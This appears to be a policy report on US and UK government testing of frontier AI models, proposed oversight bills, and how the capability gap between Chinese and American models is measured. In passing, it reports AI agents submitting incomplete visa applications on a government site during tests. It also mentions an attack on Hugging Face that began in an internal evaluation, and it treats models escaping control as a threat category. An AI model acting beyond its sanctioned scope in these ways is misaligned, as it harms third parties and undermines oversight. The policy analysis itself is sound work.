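The last row is some evidence of who does better work, but it is imperfect because developers choose whom to credit and can't describe findings from classified tests. CAISI may have found serious flaws and reported them privately.

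AISI has no legal powers over developers either, so such powers don't explain its success. It has money, staff and a stable place in government, and it finds flaws that companies want to fix. Developers that give AISI early access get skilled security testing in return.

This bargain is fragile for the UK because the most important developers are American and could stop cooperating. The two centres have agreed to share research and model testing, so the US government may learn something from British results, but it would then depend on a foreign institute for information about American companies.

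### Should the tester be closer to the White House?

Some people think that being closer to the president would give the US centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos and Fable case supports this view. People around Trump decided what would happen to the models, and the centre, which was not part of that discussion, had little effect on it.

Critics fear that the White House will change or suppress findings to suit the industry, including findings about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter, which brings executive discretion and secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Burns's removal also suggests that the White House can interfere with the centre while giving it little part in decisions.

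The informal arrangement seems likely to bring the drawbacks of closeness to the White House without securing the benefits, because it gives the White House influence over the centre but doesn't oblige officials there to read the centre's results. Congress could improve on it by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the centre to send each assessment to the White House and to congressional committees on the same day. Officials could then act quickly and would find it harder to hide a result.

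### The White House accord and its auditors

The administration has meanwhile encouraged companies to check themselves. On 29 September, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), describes four layers of checks. Each company would have controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent external auditor that assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives the results.

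The accord is voluntary, and says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. Its auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work, while a government tester finds out what the model can do, so a company could pass its audit with a model far more capable than the government realised.

Auditor independence is another problem, because the company hires the auditor, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can already limit what outside evaluators see and dispense with their evaluations. In October, California tried to address part of this problem with laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors. Illinois now requires safety audits.

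Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up on 4 October. The other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. The Force's report on risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, by around 1 February 2027.

Hashim and colleagues report that the Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their external safety auditors. The deadline makes the accord more concrete, but it is unclear what would happen to a company that missed it. A company could also meet the deadline by signing a contract, even if the auditor had not yet examined anything.

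Clayton has made incident reporting a priority. According to MeriTalk (2026), he said on 17 October that the Force wanted a prompt reporting process and was considering making it mandatory. He pointed to Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website during tests between May and August. If reporting had been required, the department might have learned of the applications sooner. Mandatory reporting would not replace testing, because a report usually comes after something has gone wrong.

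### Three bills

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for mandatory oversight. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests | Who may block a model | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |
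| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding approval for release | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | In the July version, the Commerce Secretary, if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving testers everything they need. Government evaluators would test each model before the company used it internally or released it, so a company couldn't avoid testing by keeping its best model in-house. Models would have to meet government safety standards. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties.

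The draft would also let the US centre require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities, or the inputs to developing them, grow. The centre could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. To enforce such a limit, officials would need the kind of measurements that only companies now have.

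The draft's main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. Until then, the Secretary could halt a dangerous model but might lack the tests to identify one. CAISSI's voluntary agreements would have to fill that gap, so there is good reason to fund the centre now.

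An earlier Senate bill, proposed by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, allowed much less time. It would have required the Energy Department to start testing within 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ninety days is a very short time to hire evaluators and write tests, but a programme could start with a few models and expand.

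The MONITOR Act is a licensing law under which a company would need approval, based on evaluations by independent organisations, before releasing an advanced model. It would settle who has the final say before release and could replace today's informal pressure with written rules.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the July version, in which a new under secretary of commerce would license independent assessors. According to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, that version required yearly independent audits of developers that had at least $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. Yearly audits alone could miss several generations of models.

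The July version would also have stopped states from adding certain new duties. Trahan's outline of 19 November reversed this and would keep state laws that protect people better, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The same article describes a narrower proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would probably not have covered that attack, because it began in an internal evaluation with an unreleased model.

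None of these bills is close to becoming law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democrats' majorities in the next Congress at 259 to 173 or more in the House and at least 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support a bill. If Trump vetoed it and every member voted, overriding him would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor in early December, and the other two bills had none.

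### Voluntary or compulsory access

Voluntary access let CAISI start testing quickly, without waiting for Congress, and developers often supplied versions of their models with fewer safeguards. Their engineers can help testers run a new model properly, and they may be more open about its faults if a bad result doesn't lead to a penalty. A company under legal compulsion might send only what the law requires and have its lawyers answer testers' questions.

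But a company that can refuse testing can also choose what the government gets to test. It might offer a model it expects to do well, leave out a stronger internal one, or provide access too late for the result to matter. A September letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. The signatories, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, called for mandatory, independent audits.

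Testers also depend on developers for computing power and expertise. Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that nearly 70% of AI PhD graduates go straight into the private sector. A law requiring companies to provide access doesn't by itself give a government enough experts to use that access.

CAISI apparently had access to Mythos and Fable, but nobody had to consider its results, so compulsory access would not have solved its problem. Rules that require companies to provide models therefore also need to require officials to consider the results, explain their decision and meet a deadline.

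The case for compulsory testing is stronger for models that companies don't want to show anyone. Voluntary agreements are weakest for these models, and a missed warning could do the most harm. Congress could require companies to give the government access to every frontier model before extensive internal use, and let the two sides agree on the technical arrangements. Most of the cooperation would probably survive, since companies would still want testers to find flaws before criminals do.

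On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed independent safety tests, with government power to block unsafe models, and outside evaluators with "employee-like access". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) also reports that critics think these measures would not stop the most dangerous advances. One of them, Representative Greg Casar, wants to ban superintelligent AI altogether.

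### Licensing, leaks and political control

Opponents of licensing fear that it would delay useful products and protect large companies from smaller competitors. Regulators may be too cautious, because an official who approves a model that later causes harm will get the blame, while few people notice the lost benefits of a model that is never released.

Lawmakers can reduce these burdens by covering only the largest developers. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, the sponsors make this argument for tying the original bill's duties to heavy spending on AI research. A short review also sets customers back only modestly. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, a 30-day wait leaves customers with a model that handles tasks about 16% shorter than they would have without the wait. The risk of excessive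 caution is harder to remove, but a fixed deadline and published criteria would help.

Approval before release makes the most sense for open-weight models, because a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers but can't recall published weights.

Leaks are a more practical worry, because each additional copy of a frontier model's weights gives thieves and foreign spies another target. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have increased this risk by letting the Energy Department demand model weights. Evaluators who work inside the company, as under the SAFE AI Act, don't need a copy. In March, CAISI also began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential.

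When a government tests a model on the developer's machines, the company could record the secret test questions and train on them. The most sensitive tests therefore belong on classified government systems, with a temporary copy of the model and strict control over who can access it.

The hardest objection to answer is that an administration with the power to block models could use it politically, to punish a company it dislikes or go easy on a friendly one. Burns's removal and the struggle over Mythos and Fable make this a realistic concern.

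Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near, come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

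Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The objection is reasonable because the draft would bar every other agency from suspending a model. Evidence about a model's future behaviour may also be too uncertain to satisfy a judge in time. A better arrangement would let the department halt a model for a few weeks and require the department to justify any longer block in court.

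A judge can overturn an unfair block on a model's release, but can't order one that the government never requests. So someone outside the administration has to see the test results to guard against favouritism towards a company. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would have to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk within 72 hours. Congress could require them to send the same notice to its committees.

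## Measuring the gap with foreign developers

Developers in a rival country have little reason to let a foreign government test their models before release, so officials mostly study models that are already public. They usually express the result as a *capability gap*, the number of months by which one country's best models trail another's.

On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about 8 months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about 2 months. The two estimates can differ without either side making a mistake, because each depends on which tests the evaluator uses and how it converts scores into time.

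### From test answers to one score

CAISI ran the model on nine benchmarks covering cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using an approach based on *item response theory*, which psychologists developed to score exams with questions of unequal difficulty. The approach treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. A simple average of the percentages would be misleading, because an extra point on an easy test means less than an extra point on a hard one.

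Every model has an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

This is the logistic function, the same S-shaped curve METR uses for its time horizons. When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a one-half chance of solving it. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough.

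CAISI weighted the five fields equally and divided each field's weight equally among its benchmarks. If the calculation used only the nine main tests, the single cyber test would make up a fifth of the total and each of the three mathematics tests a fifteenth. The full calculation used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, so individual tests counted for less.

CAISI reports ability in points, and each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^(460 ÷ 200), or about 12.5, times as high. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, which is a success rate of 12.5 ÷ 13.5, or about 93%.

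| Chance that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task | Predicted chance for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

In July, CAISI described its scale slightly differently, with 400 points for a tenfold increase in the odds. This would raise the factor from 12.5 to about 14 but hardly change the 93%.

The scores on individual tests show how much a single number hides:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
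|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Three mathematics tests | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |
| Overall points | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

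DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics but was far behind it in cyber security. An overall score of 800 describes neither result well, and it depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. If all nine tests had counted equally, mathematics would have made up a third of the total and the gap would probably have looked smaller. But a defence ministry might reasonably give cyber security more than a fifth of the total.

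The 12.5 figure is also a prediction about individual tasks. On the whole cyber test, GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about 5 times DeepSeek's. One reason is that benchmarks include tasks that both models nearly always solve and others that neither can, which brings their averages closer together. The size of the lead also varies with the type of work, since this averaging effect is unlikely to explain why the ratio on SWE-bench Verified was just 1.5.

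DeepSeek's cyber score is also less certain than the others because CAISI ran only some of the 285 challenges and used item response theory to estimate the overall result.

### From a score to a number of months

The American model closest to DeepSeek V4 Pro in ability was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about 8 months earlier. CAISI also fitted straight lines to the scores of each country's best models over time and again found the United States roughly 8 months ahead.

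If the American frontier rose from 800 to 1260 points in 8 months, it gained nearly 60 points a month. CAISI's margin of error for DeepSeek, 28 points either way, equals about half a month of progress at that rate. For DeepSeek's model to match Opus 4.6, as the company claims, its score would have to be about 200 points higher, which means three times the odds of success on each task. Random error in the tests is far too small to explain that disagreement.

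How a score gap is converted to months can matter more than the margin of error, because frontier scores rise in jumps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, describes three methods: counting from the release of the frontier model that scores just above the trailing model, counting from the release of the one that scores just below it, or comparing smooth trend lines.

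Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, between GPT-5 (150, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). K2.6 is about 5 months behind if measured from Gemini 3 Pro's release and more than 8 months behind if measured from GPT-5's. Drawing a straight line between those two models' scores gives a gap of just under 7 months. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they treat both sides alike and show whether the gap is changing, though they can hide a sudden change of pace.

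The same gap in months can also mean different gaps in ability, depending on how fast models improve. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 7 months, a country 8 months behind has models that can handle tasks a bit less than half as long as its rival's models can. If it doubles every 4 months, they can handle tasks only a quarter as long. So if progress speeds up, a country could stay 8 months behind while its models fall further short of the frontier.

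It isn't clear whether the gap has been growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while an independent index from the research firm Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant one. CAISI counts a model only if it beats every earlier one from its country, so each trend line is based on few models, and one or two strong releases could change its slope.

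### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of the gap already differed widely when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. Stanford's AI Index suggested that China had largely erased that lead.

Some estimates differ because they compare different groups of models. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. For 2026, it compared open-weight models with closed ones and found an average gap of four months. These comparisons measure different gaps, because Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed and American companies also publish weights. People often treat the two gaps as the same because the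 best open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

Even the four-month estimate depends on how index points are converted into time. Epoch AI also expresses this gap as 8 points on its index. The frontier has been rising by about 15 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take more than six months.

Other estimates cover only one field. In July, AISI published its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber security. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI used 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, and the gap was somewhat longer in its simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack. A later estimate, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

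The choice of tests explains most of the difference between CAISI's figure and DeepSeek's. DeepSeek reported benchmarks on which its model was roughly level with the American frontier, and CAISI added others on which it trailed. When CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests, it got the same result, so the company doesn't seem to have invented its numbers.

A company can also raise its scores on popular tests without cheating. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many AI companies buy training data related to the benchmarks where they lag. This may improve a model more on those tests than on other work.

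Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared results on published and unpublished tests before the release of GLM-5.2. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that he found a gap of four to six months on published tests and eight to ten on unpublished ones. He suggested that Chinese companies were teaching to the test, possibly without meaning to.

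| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results, as read by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 2 months |
| CAISI | The same models on CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, quoted by Clark | Open-weight and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
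| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times | Chinese and American models on published tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times | Chinese and American models on private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Some sources give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. These percentages don't convert directly into months, and near the top of a test, a small gap in scores can mean a large difference in error rates. GPT-5.5 scores 96% on GPQA-Diamond and DeepSeek scores 90%, so DeepSeek gets two and a half times as many questions wrong.

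Comparing models over several years is also difficult. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single fixed set of benchmarks gives a misleading history. Item response theory can link old and new tests, but the newer ones may measure different abilities.

### Can outsiders trust CAISI's private tests?

PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. Because the tasks are secret, outsiders can't check whether they are fair or whether CAISI scored them correctly.

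The Decoder suggested that the centre probably has its own political agenda. The Commerce Department had given critics some reason to think so in 2025, when it published CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and credited President Trump's AI plan.

CAISI states that it committed to its overall set of tests in advance and did not select them by their results. It could still have chosen tests that it expected to favour American models, and outsiders cannot verify when it fixed the list. CAISI could answer much of this criticism by publishing the list before each evaluation and letting AISI run PortBench independently.

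Other evidence suggests that bias alone does not explain CAISI's result. DeepSeek was also far behind on the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which are unpublished too but were written by ARC Prize, not CAISI. In Norway, Tveit Ihle found a similar gap on private tests. For unfamiliar work, 8 months is a better estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag than 2, but this may not hold for all work.

### Release dates and prices

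All these estimates count from the release of a model, not from when its developer could first use it. To compare when each developer had a given capability, an evaluator would have to calculate

gap in development = gap in release + months the leader waited − months the follower waited.

Suppose an American company used its model internally for three months before releasing it, while a Chinese company used a comparable one for one month. A release gap of 8 months would then mean a development gap of 10. If the Chinese company had instead waited longer than the American one, the development gap would be less than 8 months. Governments rarely know how long either company waited.

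In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger thezvi accepted that one could make a case for a gap of four to seven months, but only by counting from public release and leaving out Anthropic's Mythos models, which were not generally available. A government can leave those models out when assessing what a rival could buy, but not when assessing who is ahead.

The gap also depends on price. CAISI's first evaluation found DeepSeek's models behind on both cost and performance. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI gave models the same token budget in its ability tests, but someone with a fixed amount of money can buy more attempts from a cheaper model. The gap per dollar may therefore be smaller than the one CAISI measured.

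### Chinese models since DeepSeek V4

The administration's halt on published assessments in June evidently didn't cover Chinese models, because CAISI published evaluations of two more in July.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber security, it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was only about four months older. AISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in its own cyber tests.

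CAISI seems to have tested GLM-5.2 fairly. It used Z.ai's recommended settings and a special prompt for the mathematics tests, without which scores were 5–10% lower. But the fall in the gap from 8 months to 6 doesn't prove that China was catching up, because the tests had changed. The July report included no test of abstract reasoning, which had been one of DeepSeek's weakest areas.

The other model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested only its cyber capabilities, because Moonshot's hosting limited which tests they could run. They did not give the gap in months. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never ran arbitrary code on a target, the most serious outcome in the test, while the best American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks on average.

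In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts. Its average was just above that of Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier, suggesting a gap of about five months. Measured by first full completion, the gap is only about three months, since Mythos Preview first completed the attack in April. The shorter estimate matters to defenders because attackers can repeat their attempts until one succeeds. Moonshot also planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July.

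K3 did much better on general tests than on these cyber ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced cyber requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would have seen few good examples of cyberattacks.

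This fits the scores but doesn't prove the accusation, since a company could also have put less effort into cyber security. If the accusation is true, part of the measured gap depends on how well American companies protect their models' outputs, and better protection could widen the gap without any change in Chinese research.

By late November, the gap appeared to have grown. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 points, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The article attributed this to tighter controls on rented chips and better defences against distillation, and suggested that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

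That figure calls for caution because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its methods, and some of the new tests lowered Chinese scores. The article also presents Epoch's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 as a gap in general intelligence, although the estimate covers only cyber security. Even so, an 18-point difference is hard to reconcile with the 3% gap that Chinese state media had reported the month before.

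### What tests of released models miss

An evaluator can't test a model that it doesn't know about, so released models only give a minimum for what each country's developers can do. The true gap between Chinese and American developers could be larger or smaller than the gap between their released models, depending on which side is holding back more capability.

Closed models are also difficult for a foreign government to test. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, but it could not do this with Alibaba's Qwen 4, which customers can use only through the company's service. The company could record the test questions, and a tester could not be sure that every customer gets the same version.

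For most other governments, the closed models are the American ones. In June, according to Hindustan Times, the US government barred non-Americans from using Fable 5, and Anthropic then switched it off for everyone. A foreign evaluator halfway through a test would have had to stop.

The measured gap also depends on which versions of the models an evaluator can access. For its ability tests, CAISI used versions of the leading American models with some safeguards turned off. A Chinese evaluator would normally get only the public versions, which refuse much cyber work. The two governments could therefore run the same cyber test on the same models and reach different conclusions about the American lead.

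Military systems are even harder to assess. An army can train an open-weight model further on secret data and connect it to its own sensors and weapons, and no public benchmark would show the result. A lead in models also doesn't show how many copies each country can run, which depends on its chips.

If spies copied the weights of an American model, the gap could close suddenly, but tests of released Chinese models would not reveal this unless somebody released the stolen model. The defence act for fiscal 2026 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

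### Evidence that needs no permission

Governments can gather some of this missing information without a rival's consent. Research papers can reveal a new method before it appears in a product, although a company can stop publishing once its work becomes valuable. Job advertisements may show what a company plans to build, but not whether it succeeds.

Stock exchanges provide more reliable figures. In January 2026, Z.ai became the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares. CAISI noted that the company's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022, while its market value rose from $7 billion to about $65 billion by July. These figures help officials estimate how much Z.ai can spend on training an unreleased model, though they don't show what the model can do.

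Data on chip flows helps in the same way, though smuggling makes it less certain. Intelligence services may be the only source on secret models and military projects, so officials should compare their reports with public evidence. If an agency reports that a Chinese company has a model as good as the best American ones, analysts can check whether the company has enough chips to have trained it and whether its next release improves as much as the report implies.

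### What the Pentagon must report

Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, reproduced by AGORA, requires the AI Futures Steering Committee to assess how US adversaries' AI technology, military operations and doctrine may develop, including any attempt to build AGI. The committee must also analyse the threat from their use of advanced AI and develop ways to counter it. The law doesn't name the adversaries, but Basumallik and colleagues think China is probably the main one.

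This covers much more than a capability gap, because a country with weaker models could gain more from them if its armed forces adopted them faster. The committee could bring together the evidence, since the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it and its members include the Pentagon's intelligence chief.

The law doesn't define AGI, which also matters for measuring the gap with foreign developers. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* uses IBM's definition, AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities at any task. By that standard, an adversary could have models that transform warfare and still be far from AGI.

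Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues warn that its busy members may delegate the work to less powerful subordinates. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon for a briefing within 60 days on its plans and suggested areas of focus related to competition with China.

The committee's report is due in January. To make it useful, the committee could report the gap separately for each field that matters to the military and name the tests and dates behind each figure. The committee will have 11 months left after the report is due, so it could also update the figures before the end of the year.

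The same act makes part of this work harder by barring the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek or, more generally, from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Secretary of Defense can grant waivers case by case, including for research and evaluation. Pentagon testers therefore seem to need a waiver to run the models they most need to study. A standing waiver for isolated test systems would avoid delays.

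Congress may add to these duties. Basumallik and colleagues report that the drafts of the fiscal 2027 defence act include provisions on adversaries' AI capabilities and on reporting AI incidents within the Pentagon.

### What agreed inspections could establish

If two governments agreed to limit AI development, each would want proof that the other was complying. Scher and Thiergart examined how the governments might get that proof, assuming that both had the political will for an agreement and that a well-resourced state might try to cheat.

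| Method | What it could show | How feasible they think it is |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to declared data centres | Where the chips are | Possible immediately, if inspectors get access |
| Chips that report their location | Where the chips are, without visits | Probably needs better protection against tampering |
| Accounting for chip use | Whether a known site carried out a large training run | Difficult, especially without a facility that both sides trust |
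| Limits on data links between groups of chips | That the chips can't efficiently join a large training run | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access |
| Secure processors added to chips | Whether a chip is doing the declared work | One version could take less than two years to design and test |
| Joint testing on secure hardware | That the model tested is the one in use | Simple versions soon, but current chips may not resist a determined state |
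| Interviews and whistleblowers | Many kinds of claims about models and chips | Likely to be effective, with strong precedent |

These estimates date from late 2024, when most of the methods in the study still needed years of research. But the two authors argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. The main obstacle to an early agreement may therefore be political, because governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable facilities.

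Joint testing could address the biggest weakness of today's comparisons by letting one government evaluate another's unreleased model without taking a copy. Secure hardware could protect both the model and the test questions. A country could still present a weaker model and hide a stronger one, so inspectors would also have to account for its chips.

Scher and Thiergart add that international cooperation might not be necessary in the short term if the United States kept its lead through strong chip controls and very good security. The US government could then control frontier development through domestic law. This strategy depends heavily on the size of the lead. An 8-month lead would give the government little time, and a 2-month lead almost none.

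The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. The talks don't give either side a right to inspect anything, but as a much easier first step, each government could run an agreed set of tests on the same open-weight model and compare scores. If the scores differed, their experts could work out why without revealing a secret model. The two sides would then have a tested method to use if they later agreed to examine unreleased models.
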